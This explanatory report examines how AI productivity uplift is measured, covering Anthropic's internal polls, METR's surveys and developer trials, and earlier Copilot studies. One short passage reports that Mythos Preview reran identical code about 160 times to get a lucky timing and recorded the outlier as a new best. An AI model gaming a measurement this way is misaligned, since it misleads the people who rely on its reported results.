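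The median is the middle answer. The geometric mean of five answers is the fifth root of their product. If five people answer 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, the median and the geometric mean are both 4, while the ordinary mean is 6.2. If the last person says 100 instead of 16, the median is still 4, but the geometric mean rises to 5.8 and the ordinary mean to 23.

Anthropic's two averages roughly agree, so a few very high answers probably don't explain the result. Fourfold was a typical answer, although the card describes the spread as wide. But if most respondents made the same mistake, averaging their answers would not correct it.

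The Opus 4.6 figures need more care because one of the 16 respondents can move the mean a lot. If only one respondent gave the top answer of 700%, the other 15 averaged about 115%, and that answer raised the mean from about 2.2 to 2.5 times. The twofold median is better to compare with the fourfold estimate for Mythos Preview.

The second poll covered far more people than the first, and a different group can give a different median even if nobody's productivity has changed. The rise in the median therefore need not mean that people who already produced twice as much with Opus 4.6 doubled their output again within weeks of getting a new model, which would be remarkable.

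The second poll also came early. Anthropic's staff first got access to Mythos Preview on 24 February, so anyone who answered in March had used it for five weeks at most. People notice that a new tool has cut a day-long job to an hour sooner than they notice which jobs are still slow and now take up their week.

In the first weeks of internal use, Anthropic staff claimed several times that Mythos Preview had independently made a major research contribution. The company followed up on each claim and found that the contribution was real, but smaller than staff had first thought or of a different kind. Sometimes the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. In other cases, the full timeline made it less clear who deserved the credit. Anthropic acknowledges that it concentrated on claims in the model's favor, which biases the exercise because it was unlikely to find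 contributions that staff had underrated.

### One week of work, four speedups

Redwood Research objected that the Mythos Preview card left it unclear what "productivity uplift" meant. The definition matters because people can truthfully report very different speedups for the same week, depending on how they define the term. Anthropic published more about its method later in April, in the system card for Opus 4.7, and gave the fuller wording in its June essay.

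A hypothetical researcher works forty hours a week. Without AI, an experiment takes her five hours to code and five to analyze, so she finishes four a week. AI cuts the coding to one hour and doesn't help with the analysis, so each experiment now takes six hours. She runs five and spends the remaining ten hours using AI to build software tools that would have taken fifty hours by hand. Her team values the tools as much as two more experiments.

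| Question | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| How much faster does she code an experiment? | 5 ÷ 1 | 5× |
| How much longer would this week's work have taken without AI? | (5 × 10 + 50) ÷ 40 | 2.5× |
| How much more valuable is her week's work? | (5 + 2) ÷ 4 | 1.75× |
| How much faster could she do the work of an old week? | 40 ÷ (4 × 6) | 1.67× |

The March poll's wording is closest to the last question, because it restricts the comparison to projects people would have worked on anyway. A respondent who read it quickly might count the tools and answer 2.5, or think mainly of the coding and answer 5. The poll could therefore overstate the gain by a factor of three, even though nobody in this example has misjudged how long anything takes.

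Anthropic's question in 2025 was even vaguer. The rise from 1.5 times then to four times in March 2026 reflects a different question and different respondents as well as better models, so it can't be read as a growth rate.

The Redwood Research post estimates that Mythos Preview helped Anthropic about as much as having its technical staff work 1.55 times as fast at everything without AI. For research engineering alone, the estimate is 1.75. Its author calls these imprecise, low-confidence guesses, but believes that Anthropic employees who have thought about this in some detail would put the figure closer to 1.5 than to 4. If that is right, much of the gap between the poll and the sceptics comes from people answering different questions.

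### Replacing a junior researcher

The 18-person poll avoids some of these difficulties because respondents judged the model instead of a change in output. One respondent thought Anthropic already had a drop-in replacement for an entry-level research scientist or engineer. Four gave Mythos Preview a 50% chance of becoming one after three months of work on its scaffolding, the software that connects a model to tools and manages its steps.

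These answers also depended on how people understood the question. Anthropic didn't talk the question through with respondents this time, but suspected that doing so would lower the numbers, as it had with the previous model. With only 18 respondents, one positive answer would be compatible with a true share from under 1% to about 27%, even if they had been a random sample of the technical staff.

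Respondents said the model was worse than an entry-level employee at managing ambiguous week-long tasks, understanding the organization's priorities, and checking its own work. They also mentioned "taste", following instructions, and "epistemics", roughly the ability to tell what the evidence supports.

The card includes examples from internal use. After Mythos Preview finished making a program faster, it ran about 160 more experiments, most of which reran identical code to get a lucky measurement, and it recorded one outlier as a new best. In another session, an employee asked it to write a technical tutorial and twice told it to check the facts, but kept finding errors.

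The two Mythos Preview polls are compatible. A model can do most of the coding and testing, and greatly increase a researcher's output, while still needing the researcher to choose the task and notice when a result is wrong. The answers about replacement, which were much less dramatic than the output estimates, may be more informative about timelines because they better show how close AI is to doing research without people.

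Later in April, Anthropic published a longer survey about Mythos Preview in the Opus 4.7 card. According to thezvi's review of the card, *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, respondents gave the model nearly even odds of completing ambiguous week-long tasks and thought it would probably manage well-defined ones. Far more thought a full replacement was likely within three months than thought it had already arrived, though most thought neither. Answers about tasks of a stated length are easier to check than answers about productivity, because someone can give the model such a task and see whether it succeeds.

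Anthropic reached a similar judgment about its next generation of models. It wrote in the June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 that the model was still "well below" the company's human engineers at AI research and development, and that METR's testing was consistent with this.

### METR's survey of 349 technical workers

From February to April 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers about speed and value. The respondents included 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, 129 academics and PhD students, and 48 founders and managers. On average, they had been programming for 12 years and using coding agents for seven months. Most didn't work at frontier labs, so the survey is more useful for comparing the questions about speed and value than for estimating how much Anthropic's researchers gain.

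The speed question gave a median of 3×. METR then asked about value in three ways, defining it as whatever the respondent, their team or their leadership would find valuable:

- how many months they would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's;
- how many copies of themselves, with the same skills but no AI, their team would need to replace them;
- what fraction of the value they would have delivered without AI.

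The medians for these questions were between 1.4× and 2×.

METR expected speed estimates to be higher than value estimates because of Cadillac tasks, but was surprised that the difference wasn't larger. If Anthropic's fourfold figure were a speed estimate, and speed exceeded value by the same proportion as METR found, the value uplift would be roughly 1.9 to 2.7 times. This conversion is very rough. Anthropic's wording already tried to exclude Cadillac tasks, so answers from respondents who followed it would need a smaller correction, or none.

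The answers about value were less consistent than METR had hoped. METR designed the months question and the fraction question to measure the same thing. If last month's work would have taken two months without AI, a month without AI should have produced about half the value. But someone who answers "two months" to the first question and "70%" to the second has reported a gain of 100% in one answer and about 40% in the other.

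Both answers could be right if people do their most important work first, because half the tasks might then account for 70% of the value. People may also find such questions hard. METR found that respondents differed in which version they preferred, but using each person's preferred version made little difference to the results.

METR filtered out only 10 of its original 359 responses for poor quality, although only about a third of respondents passed all of its checks. The most common problem was an impossible division of working time. Most of METR's main findings hold up under a stricter or looser filter, but the 3× median for speed can change.

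Selection could matter more than any of this. METR found participants through GitHub, university and conference directories, its staff's professional networks and X. Only about 2% of the people it emailed took part. Those who finished a long survey about AI may have thought about AI more than most people, or have unusual views on it. METR paid around 70% of participants an average of $200 each, which may have attracted some people who would otherwise have ignored the invitation.

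Respondents' median value uplift was 1.3× for March 2025, from memory, and 2× for March 2026, and they forecast 2.5× for March 2027. They expected a smaller percentage rise over the coming year (25%) than they remembered over the past one (about 54%). This slowdown is weak evidence because it relies on a recollection and a guess about models that don't exist yet.

The 1.3× figure matches what developers in METR's early 2025 trial believed about their own speed, but the trial measured a slowdown. The agreement shows that people's impressions of that period are consistent, but not that they are accurate.

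### Why METR's own staff gave the lowest answers

METR's staff reported smaller value gains than any other group in the survey. METR offers four possible explanations:

1. They knew about the organization's research on the perception gap and lowered their estimates, which brought them closer to the truth.
2. They knew about that research and lowered their estimates too far.
3. They do different work from the other respondents.
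4. They have less freedom to move toward tasks where AI adds a lot of value.

METR's staff may have given lower answers because they knew how badly people can misjudge AI's help and so estimated more accurately, in which case the other groups probably overestimated their gains. Another explanation is that their work simply suits AI less well. If so, their low answers aren't evidence about anyone else's gains. METR leans weakly toward the first explanation but can't demonstrate it.

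A simpler explanation may be that differing response rates make METR's staff look unusually sceptical, even if they are ordinary users. The staff and their contacts responded at a much higher rate than people METR emailed. When most of a group responds, the results include people with little to report, while a 2% response may come mainly from people who find AI very useful.

Their answers fit a pattern at Anthropic, where staff had lowered their answers to the replacement question for an earlier model after talking it through. According to the Redwood Research post, well-informed employees would give a lower productivity figure too. People seem to give smaller numbers when they have thought about what the question means. This doesn't prove that the smaller numbers are correct, but it makes a quick Slack poll a poor way to settle whether the gain is fourfold.

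### Claims of tenfold gains

METR examined the seven respondents who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could find public work by only two of them. In both cases, METR was confident that the respondent had overstated the gain, or at least that the far more valuable work wasn't publicly visible.

The other five cases were harder to judge. Two respondents described what their agents could do in ways that made METR suspicious. One seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, though METR thought this was better described as more output than as more valuable output. METR didn't have enough information about the last two.

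Two cases can't show that every tenfold claim is false, and valuable work may take months to become public or, especially at frontier labs, never become public. Still, the result is a reason to ask for evidence before accepting claims of very large productivity gains, including the later report that Anthropic employees with the company's best internal model considered themselves about twelve times as productive.

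METR also asked respondents what they would give up to keep their AI tools for a month, and the median answer came to 29% of a month's salary. If pay exactly matched the value of a person's work, this would imply a value uplift of about 1.4 (1 ÷ 0.71). But employers receive most of the benefit when an employee produces more, so the employee has little reason to give up salary equal to the full benefit. METR also had Claude estimate the salaries from each person's employer and location, and some respondents offered more than their entire estimated pay. METR considers this evidence weak.

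### What METR advises the labs to ask

METR still wants AI companies to run surveys like this, but with three main changes. It wants them to ask about value instead of speed, because value is closer to how much an employee contributes to AI progress. It also wants them to ask managers, or researchers who study productivity, about their colleagues' gains, and to survey enough people for the result to be informative.

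Managers may give more grounded and less biased answers than their staff because they are closer to decisions about which AI tools are worth paying for. They can also compare a team's output this quarter with its output a year ago, while an individual has to imagine a month without AI. But managers at an AI company have the same commercial interest in a high answer as everyone else there. They may also see the extra output but not the hours their staff spent correcting it. A company could learn more by asking managers and their staff the same question and publishing the difference.

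Redwood Research wants the surveys to include employees who understand the different meanings of uplift. This would reduce careless answers, but it could introduce a selection effect, because people who have studied the definitions closely may also have strong views about AI timelines.

METR suggests a more demanding way to check what people say their tools are worth. A company could ask employees how much compensation they would accept to lose AI for a month, then take it away from some of them. Employees would have a reason to answer carefully, and the company could see how much work got done without AI. A lab that believes AI has made its staff several times as productive would find this expensive, but it could also learn the most.

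So far the evidence comes from very few organizations. When METR listed earlier surveys of engineers and researchers similar to those at major AI companies, every example came from Anthropic or from METR's own trial. METR would like several large AI companies to use the same questions, and it hopes to survey its own participants again. Asking them in 2027 would show whether they report the 2.5× they predicted.

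## The 2025 trial in which developers felt faster but were slower

In the first half of 2025, METR ran an experiment that compared programmers' beliefs about how much AI helped them with their recorded working times. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes how 16 experienced programmers completed 246 real tasks, some with AI and some without. Afterwards the programmers believed that AI had cut their working time by a fifth, when it had actually added about a fifth.

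METR (2025) ran the trial because tracking how much AI tools could accelerate AI research is one of its top priorities. The developers mostly used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic has released much stronger models since. The slowdown was therefore measured with early-2025 tools and doesn't show how much AI helps programmers now. Developers' misjudgment of their own speed may outlast the slowdown, because better tools don't necessarily make people better at judging how much the tools help.

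### How the trial worked

METR looked for regular contributors to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. Fifty-one developers filled in a form, and METR narrowed them down to about 20 who knew their project well and had the time. A few dropped out, and METR excluded one for widespread cheating. The remaining 16 had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The projects included scikit-learn, a library for machine learning, and GHC, a compiler for the Haskell programming language. On average, the projects were about ten years old and had 1.1 million lines of code.

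Each developer listed tasks they wanted to do anyway, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature. METR asked them to split any task that would take more than about two hours. After the developer forecast how long a task would take with and without AI, METR used a simulated coin flip to assign it to one of two groups. In the AI-allowed group (136 completed tasks), developers could use any AI tool they liked, or none. In the other group (110 tasks), they could use search engines but no generative AI.

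The developers wrote their task lists before the coin flip, so they couldn't define a task differently to suit AI. Some earlier studies instead counted lines of code or pull requests, which AI can inflate.

Most of the developers used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in coding agent. METR provided subscriptions and trained each developer in a half-hour call. The developers usually recorded their screens, and they noted how much active time each task took, including time spent on changes a reviewer asked for.

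METR paid the developers $150 an hour. It had considered a bonus for each finished task, but worried that they would split their tasks into smaller ones or lower their standards to collect more bonuses. Hourly pay gave them no reason to hurry, but the pay was the same with and without AI, so it would distort the comparison only if it made them dawdle more when using AI.

### From recorded times to one percentage

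AI-allowed tasks took 34% longer on average, but that group had by chance been given slightly harder tasks. The developers had forecast that those tasks would take an average of 116 minutes without AI, against 106 minutes for the others. Dividing 1.34 by 116/106 to adjust for this leaves a slowdown of about 22%, so roughly a third of the raw difference probably came from the harder tasks.

METR made this correction with a regression, a method for estimating one influence while allowing for another:

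log T = α + β × AI + δ × log F + ε

T is the time a task took, and F is the developer's forecast of the time it would take without AI. The variable AI is 1 if METR allowed AI on the task and 0 if it didn't. δ describes how closely actual times follow the forecasts, α is a constant, and ε covers everything else that makes a task run long or short. METR wanted to estimate β, the effect of allowing AI. Because the equation uses logarithms, β corresponds to the same percentage change for a twenty-minute task as for a three-hour one. METR found that allowing AI increased task time by 19%, which corresponds to a β of about 0.174, since e^0.174 is 1.19.

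METR later restated the 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of effects that fit the data, as 2% to 39% more time. So AI may have slowed these developers only slightly or by a lot.

Becker and colleagues also calculated the effect in other ways. On tasks with usable recordings, they found a 25% slowdown based on recording length, almost the same as the 24% from the developers' own time logs. Some tasks had not yet gone through review when the trial ended, but even extreme assumptions about how much work remained on them gave slowdowns of 14% and 23%. The direction of the result doesn't seem to depend on one choice in the analysis.

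### Expected, believed and measured

METR asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts to predict the result. Some of the machine-learning experts worked at frontier labs. METR described the trial's design to the forecasters, including how many of the developers had used AI tools before, and offered most of them up to $50 for an accurate prediction.

| | Change in time with AI | A task that takes 60 minutes without AI |
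|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% less | 37 minutes |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 38% less | 37 minutes |
| Developers' forecast | 24% less | 46 minutes |
| Developers' belief afterwards | 20% less | 48 minutes |
| Measured | 19% more (2% to 39% more) | 71 minutes (61 to 83) |

The developers believed they had worked 1.25 times as fast with AI (60 ÷ 48), but they had actually worked 0.84 times as fast (60 ÷ 71). They overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5.

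The gap between belief and measurement is better supported than the slowdown itself. Even if the true effect was at the bottom of the interval, where AI hardly slowed developers, their belief that it saved a fifth of their time would still be badly wrong. But that one-fifth figure is also rough, because it comes from a single exit survey question that asked each developer for one number covering all their tasks, such as 2 for "2x faster" or 0.5 for "2x slower".

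The developers weren't bad at estimating in general, since their forecasts of how long tasks would take had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, where 1 would be a perfect match. They also had some idea of which tasks AI would help with. AI didn't slow them down on the tasks where they forecast the largest savings, a reduction of a third or more in the time needed, and the slowdown grew as the forecast savings shrank. But they overestimated the savings across the whole range. People's reports of which tasks AI helps with may therefore deserve more trust than their reports of how much it helps.

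### Why AI may have slowed them down

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown. They found evidence for five and against six, and couldn't tell for the other ten. This evidence is much weaker than the main result because the trial randomized whether a developer could use AI on a task, but not how well the developer knew the code or how large the project was. METR calls the analysis speculative and warns against relying on any single piece of it.

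One likely cause is that the developers already knew what to do. For tasks in the second half of the trial, METR asked them how experienced they were with that type of work and whether they would need to look anything up. AI slowed them more on tasks they knew well and could do from memory. One developer, the dedicated maintainer of a specialized part of a project, thought there was "no way" an agent could do better. Another developer, by contrast, had never used Git hooks (scripts that run automatically when someone saves or shares code) and estimated that the task would have taken three more hours without AI, though the trial showed that such estimates are unreliable.

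The size of the projects may also have mattered. Developers complained that the AI made odd changes in other parts of the code, which they then had to find and remove. One felt that it had introduced as many errors as it fixed during a large restructuring. But the evidence is limited to such comments and a contrast with earlier studies, in which AI sped people up on small, self-contained exercises. METR didn't run the same trial on small projects.

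Much of the knowledge behind an old project isn't written down. A developer may know that a strange line of code has to stay because some users still depend on it, but an AI model can't learn that from reading the file. One participant compared AI to a new contributor who doesn't pick the right place to make a change. This cause is hard to separate from the previous two, since old, large projects accumulate unwritten knowledge, and the people who know the code best are the ones who have it.

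More direct evidence suggests that the AI's output was often not good enough. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the changes the AI proposed in Cursor. Rejected changes still took time, because developers had to ask for them, wait for them, and read or test them. One developer spent at least an hour using AI to try to solve a problem, then discarded the changes and did the task by hand. Accepted code also needed work. Three quarters of the developers said they read every line of it, and 56% said they often had to make major changes.

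METR had people watch 143 hours of screen recordings and label what the developer was doing, to within about ten seconds. After METR removed faulty recordings and cases of cheating, 84 hours remained. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information. They spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output, 4% waiting for it, and some time writing prompts. The screen was also inactive for a somewhat larger share of the time.

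For the 60-minute task that takes 71 minutes with AI, those shares come to about six minutes of reviewing and three of waiting, or nine of the eleven extra minutes. Prompting, idle time or slower work elsewhere must account for the rest, which is more than two minutes if AI also saved some typing. The calculation is approximate because the labelers started with the shortest recordings, and those tasks may have been unusual.

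None of this explains why the developers kept using AI. They could have avoided a lasting slowdown by ignoring it, but they used it on about 84% of the AI-allowed tasks that METR checked. METR's explanation is over-optimism, the fifth of its likely causes of the slowdown. Developers who think a tool saves them time have no reason to stop using it, so the perception gap may have contributed to the slowdown as well as hiding it.

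### Why they didn't notice

Estimating the time AI saved means comparing how long a task took with AI to how long it would have taken without it. The developers had good information on how long tasks took with AI, since they logged the times themselves and the logs gave nearly the same slowdown as the recordings. They probably misjudged how long the tasks would have taken without it. If a task took 71 minutes with AI and the developer thinks AI cut the time by 20%, the developer must believe the task would otherwise have taken 89 minutes (71 ÷ 0.8), when it would really have taken 60.

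Developers can't see how long a task would have taken without AI, because they don't do the same task twice. Each developer in the trial completed about 15 tasks on average, and a task that ran long might have been harder than it looked. METR could find the slowdown only by randomly assigning many tasks to be done with AI allowed or not allowed, then comparing the averages. A programmer at work has no such comparison, and after a year of using AI for everything may hardly remember what working without it was like.

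Some people suspect that developers forget to count the time they spend waiting for the AI, but this is too little time to explain the whole error. One participant said he went on Twitter while the AI worked. Waiting and reviewing together took 13% of the time. If the developer forgot all of it, the 71-minute task would feel like 62 minutes, which is still longer than 60 and well above 48.

The ease of working with AI may explain more of the developers' overestimate. Quentin Anthony, a participant who trains AI models for a living, told Engineering Enablement, a newsletter about developer productivity, that people overestimate the speedup "because it's so much fun to use AI". When AI solves a stubborn bug, he said, people remember that talking it through was more pleasant than grinding away alone, and don't think about how long it took. Someone who judges a day's progress by how tired they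 are at the end will think easier work went faster.

Of the other participants, one told METR that working with AI "felt like less effort", while another noticed no difference. After the trial, 69% of the developers kept using Cursor. Becker and colleagues take this as a sign that the developers got some value from it, and doubt that mistaken beliefs about speed are the whole reason. A person might reasonably choose to work somewhat more slowly if the work is easier, but that doesn't get a model built sooner.

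Anthony also described how a few quick successes can mislead people. AI can write documentation or a routine test in ten seconds, which is such a relief that they start to give it other kinds of work. When it struggles, they have already spent half an hour and don't want to start over, so they spend another half hour. He recommends a time limit, and if the AI hasn't written a function after ten minutes, he writes it himself.

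A simpler explanation may be that some developers were repeating their earlier forecasts. They had predicted how much time AI would save on every task, and those predictions came to 24%, close to the final estimate of 20%. Exit interviews took place between a day and about six weeks after a developer's last task. METR designed the trial to measure AI's effect on time and didn't test any of these explanations for the error, so they remain conjecture, even where a participant finds one convincing.

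### Few developers, new tools and missing tasks

The sample was small, with only 16 people. METR estimates that 12 of them (75%) were slower with AI, and the other four may have gained. Anthony was one of those who got faster, and he had expected the same for everyone. When METR sent him a draft of the paper, the average slowdown shocked him. His speedup is based on very little data, because the one participant listed for his project, GPT-NeoX, completed only ten tasks, five with AI allowed and five without.

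The interval also depends on how METR accounts for the small number of developers. Its usual calculation treats the 246 tasks as the basic unit. When METR instead allowed for the possibility that a different group of developers would have given different results, one method produced a somewhat wider interval. The published interval starts at a 2% slowdown, so a wider one could include no slowdown. METR prefers its original version partly because it randomly assigned individual tasks, rather than developers, to the two groups. That is a reasonable defense of the estimate for these 16 people, but a weaker one if the estimate is applied to programmers in general.

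Another objection is that METR measured developers who were still learning to use the tools, and that the slowdown would have disappeared with practice. Willison (2025), a programmer and blogger, argued that learning to use AI tools well takes much longer than most people expect. Nearly all the developers had used chatbots such as ChatGPT, but only 44% had used Cursor before.

The paper at first seemed to offer some support for this, because the one developer with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience was faster with AI. After publication, a second developer, whom AI had slowed down, told METR that he had misreported his experience and had used Cursor for over 100 hours before the trial. With his tasks included, the estimate for the most experienced users fell from a speedup of about 25% to roughly zero.

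METR also found a similar slowdown among people who had used Cursor before and people who hadn't, and no clear improvement over the first 50 hours of use. Leaving out each person's first eight AI-allowed tasks made little difference. These checks suggest that half a day of practice wouldn't have removed the slowdown, but they can't rule out skills that take hundreds of hours to learn. METR points out that even a trial with very experienced users would be hard to interpret, because people who rely on AI may get worse at working without it. AI would then appear to help them more, even if they were no faster than before.

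Anthony disagreed with critics who suggested that the participants were just weak developers. He had read the public records of their work and thought they were good engineers who had often used AI for tasks that the models of the time couldn't handle. He also thought that prompting and engineering are separate skills.

The trial may also have missed the work that AI suits best. Developers chose which tasks to submit, so they could leave out any they didn't want to do without AI. One participant told METR afterwards that he probably wouldn't join another such trial, because he didn't want to do half his work without AI. People who felt that way from the start may never have applied, although METR says nobody raised this during recruitment. The two-hour limit also excluded larger tasks, and one developer described the tasks as his usual work "but sampled from the small end". METR isn't sure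 whether this made AI look more or less helpful, because small, well-defined tasks are easier for AI but also easy for an expert.

These gaps limit how far the result extends beyond the trial, but they don't explain why the tasks developers did submit took longer with AI. Something besides AI would have to differ between the two groups of tasks to explain that. Developers chose the order of their tasks, so they might have saved the ones without AI for times when they had more energy. METR heard of nobody doing this but can't rule it out. Several developers said that being in a study had led them to use AI more than was useful, though METR found no clear difference between their results and those of developers who used it as they normally would.

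AI might also have led developers to do more on each task. They wrote 47% more code with AI for every hour of work they had forecast, but this difference could easily be due to chance. Developers who said that AI had expanded their tasks were slowed less than the others, the opposite of what we would expect if extra work explained the slowdown.

Philipp Burckhardt, one of the participants, wrote that he would like to believe his productivity hadn't suffered, but he acknowledged that AI had "maybe even hampered my efforts", as quoted in Fortune. The trial's result for any single developer is too uncertain to settle whether AI helped or hurt them.

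Becker and colleagues did not claim that AI slows down most programmers, or that it would keep slowing down the developers in the trial. Most of the tasks dated from February and March 2025. Even then, METR had early evidence that an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the core of a solution to such tasks on its own, though it tended to omit tests and documentation. METR thought more reliable models might soon make the same developers faster. By February 2026, it believed they probably had, but its follow-up trial couldn't establish by how much.

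## Later and earlier trials of AI coding help

In August 2025 METR began a second experiment to find out how much newer tools helped. By then many open-source developers had adopted coding agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. In February 2026, Becker, Rush and colleagues reported in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that problems with the data had led METR to redesign the experiment.

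METR had data from 57 developers, who worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial, and METR kept the same basic procedure.

### What the follow-up measured

METR reports the change in working time, so its "speedup of -18%" for the returning developers means that their tasks took 18% less time with AI.

| | Change in time with AI | A task that takes 60 minutes without AI |
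|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | +19% (+2% to +39%) | 71 minutes (61 to 83) |
| Follow-up, 10 returning developers | −18% (−38% to +9%) | 49 minutes (37 to 65) |
| Follow-up, 47 new developers | −4% (−15% to +9%) | 58 minutes (51 to 65) |

Both intervals in the follow-up include zero, so both results are consistent with AI making no difference. The change among the returning developers is still striking, because they did the same kind of work under nearly the same rules. But the new figure leaves out six of the original 16, who may have differed from the other ten.

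The small gain among new developers is a little surprising. METR had suspected that large, old projects were part of the reason for the slowdown in its first trial, and it recruited the new developers from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones. If project size mattered a lot, the new developers should have gained more than the returning ones. But the confidence intervals overlap so much that the difference could be due to chance.

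### Why METR distrusts its own data

A growing share of developers told METR that they wouldn't do half their work without AI, even when METR paid them to work on tasks they had chosen. One developer from the first trial felt "torn" about coming back because they wanted to help but also wanted to keep using AI.

Between 30% and 50% of the developers who took part said they had left out some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him or her 20 hours alone.

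Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand. AI cuts seven of them to nine hours and the other three to two hours. With AI, all ten would take 69 hours instead of 100, a saving of 31%. But the developer dreads doing those three by hand, so submits only the other seven, which take 63 hours instead of 70. The trial then shows a saving of 10%. Random assignment can't correct this, because it happens after the developer has left out the tasks where AI saves the most time.

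A trial also underestimates how much AI helps when the people who gain most from it don't take part. Some developers failed to finish tasks that METR had told them to do without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If people give up on the longest tasks, the average time without AI comes out too short, which again makes AI look less helpful than it is.

METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound on the speedup. It believes only a minority of developers and tasks are missing, which limits the bias, but the missing developers may include the most active users of AI.

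The refusals to work without AI are weak evidence that AI has become very useful. METR thinks they come mainly from developers expecting more of AI, but it had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made working without AI less worthwhile, and it can't separate the two causes. Refusals also show only what developers expect from AI, and in the first trial, developers' expectations were a poor guide to its actual effect.

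Time has also become harder to record. Suppose a developer spends ten minutes instructing an agent, does something unrelated for the 40 minutes it runs, and then checks the result for ten minutes. The task took an hour by the clock but only 20 minutes of the developer's attention. If it would have taken an hour by hand, AI gave no speedup by the first measure and a threefold speedup by the second, which leaves out any time lost switching between tasks. Running several agents at once makes time even harder to record.

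Some developers also told METR that the quality of the finished code, or the amount of testing and documentation, depended on whether they had used AI. Working time doesn't capture these differences, but METR judged this problem less serious than the missing people and tasks.

### How much the missing tasks could matter

The blog post *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) used METR's published data to examine how much the effect varied. Overall, AI cut working time by about 6%. It cut the time by 12% on tasks where developers had forecast that AI would save at least an hour, and by 5% on the rest. The developer who seemed to gain the most saved 25%.

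This pattern supports METR's concern, since the tasks that developers expect AI to speed up most are also the ones they are most tempted to withhold. The evidence is weak because TFD chose the one-hour cutoff partly for the larger difference it produced, and didn't calculate how uncertain the results were. The comparison may also partly reflect the size of the tasks, since AI can save an hour only on a task that would otherwise take more than an hour.

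TFD then makes a rough allowance for the tasks and developers missing from the trial. It assumes that half of each are missing, that gains are about 7 points higher on the missing tasks (12% minus 5%), and that the missing developers gain as much as the best one in the data. Developers in the trial would then gain 6% on the included tasks and 13% on the missing ones, an average of 9.5%. The missing developers would gain 25% and 32%, an average of 28.5%. The midpoint of the two averages is 19%, close to the 20% that TFD reports.

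TFD deliberately chose assumptions that favor a large speedup, and doesn't offer 20% as a best guess. The figure could still be too low. If AI cuts a task from 20 hours to two, it saves 90% of the time, far more than any saving in this calculation.

Withheld tasks can explain only so much, however. Suppose the tasks in the trial represent half of a developer's work, measured in hours by hand, and AI saves 6% of the time on them. Even if AI did the other half instantly, the developer would be only about 2.1 times as fast overall (1 ÷ 0.47). For a fourfold speedup, AI would have to do nearly three quarters of the work instantly. Some developers may have that much work of this kind, especially those who refused to take part, but withholding a few tasks wouldn't be enough to explain a fourfold speedup.

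### Earlier trials that found gains

The early trials tested much simpler tools. In mid-2022, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues hired 95 freelance programmers to write a simple HTTP server, a program that answers requests for web pages (*The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, 2023). A randomly chosen group could use GitHub Copilot, which suggested code as they typed. Among those who finished, Copilot users took 71 minutes on average and the others took 161, a saving of 56% (95% interval 21% to 89%).

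The Copilot trial was a favorable test for AI. The server that participants wrote didn't have to handle real network traffic, it counted as finished once it passed twelve automatic tests, and participants earned more for working faster. Several of the researchers worked for Microsoft or its subsidiary GitHub, which sells Copilot.

The freelancers underestimated how much Copilot helped, the opposite of the error in METR's first trial. Copilot users guessed on average that it had raised their productivity by 35%, but they finished in 71 minutes instead of 161, which is about 2.3 times as fast. The freelancers without Copilot, who had only watched a one-minute video about it, gave the same average guess, so the users' answers may have reflected their general opinion of such tools more than their experience in the previous hour.

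Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, studied developers doing their ordinary jobs. In 2022 and 2023, Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer gave randomly chosen developers access to Copilot, or earlier access than others. Across 4,867 developers, those who used it completed 26% more pull requests a week. The standard error was about 10 points, giving a plausible range of roughly 6% to 46%. The separate estimates were 27% at Microsoft, 18% at Accenture and 54% at the manufacturer, and only Microsoft's was clearly above zero.

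Many developers who were given access to Copilot didn't use it. At Microsoft, only 8.5% signed up in the first two weeks. Cui and colleagues therefore scaled up the difference in output between developers with and without access to estimate the effect on those who used the tool. If access raises a group's output by 10% but only 40% of the group uses Copilot, the estimated effect on users is 10% ÷ 0.4, or 25%. This scaling magnifies chance differences too, which is one reason the estimate was imprecise even with thousands of developers.

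Microsoft ended its trial early because the developers without Copilot wanted it too, long before developers in METR's study refused to give up AI. Accenture abandoned another trial after layoffs affected 42% of the participants. When Cui and colleagues added rough estimates from that trial, the overall gain fell to 21%.

*How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial in which 96 Google engineers were given the same task in the summer of 2024. The engineers had to make an unfamiliar set of files record messages from an imaginary product, using Google's own systems. Those with three AI features, which completed, adjusted or wrote code, took 96 minutes on average, while the others took 114. After adjusting for the engineers' seniority and habits, Paradis and colleagues estimated that AI reduced the time taken by 21%, but the interval ran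 from 40% less time to 3% more. They acknowledged that evaluating their own company's tools could introduce bias.

Another workplace study, *Dear Diary* (2024), cites an experiment at ANZ Bank in which Copilot raised programmers' productivity on set tasks by an average of 42%. Most of these early results favored AI, but none of the studies tested an agent that could take over a whole piece of work.

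### Trials that also tested understanding

Anthropic's trial measured what programmers learned and how quickly they worked. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes for two small tasks with Trio, a Python library (a collection of ready-made code) that none of them had used. Half could ask a chat assistant that was able to write the full solution. The assistant ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024.

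The difference between the groups' average times could have been due to chance (p = 0.391). On a 27-point quiz taken afterwards without AI, the group that had used AI scored about four points lower, a gap Shen and Tamkin report as 17%.

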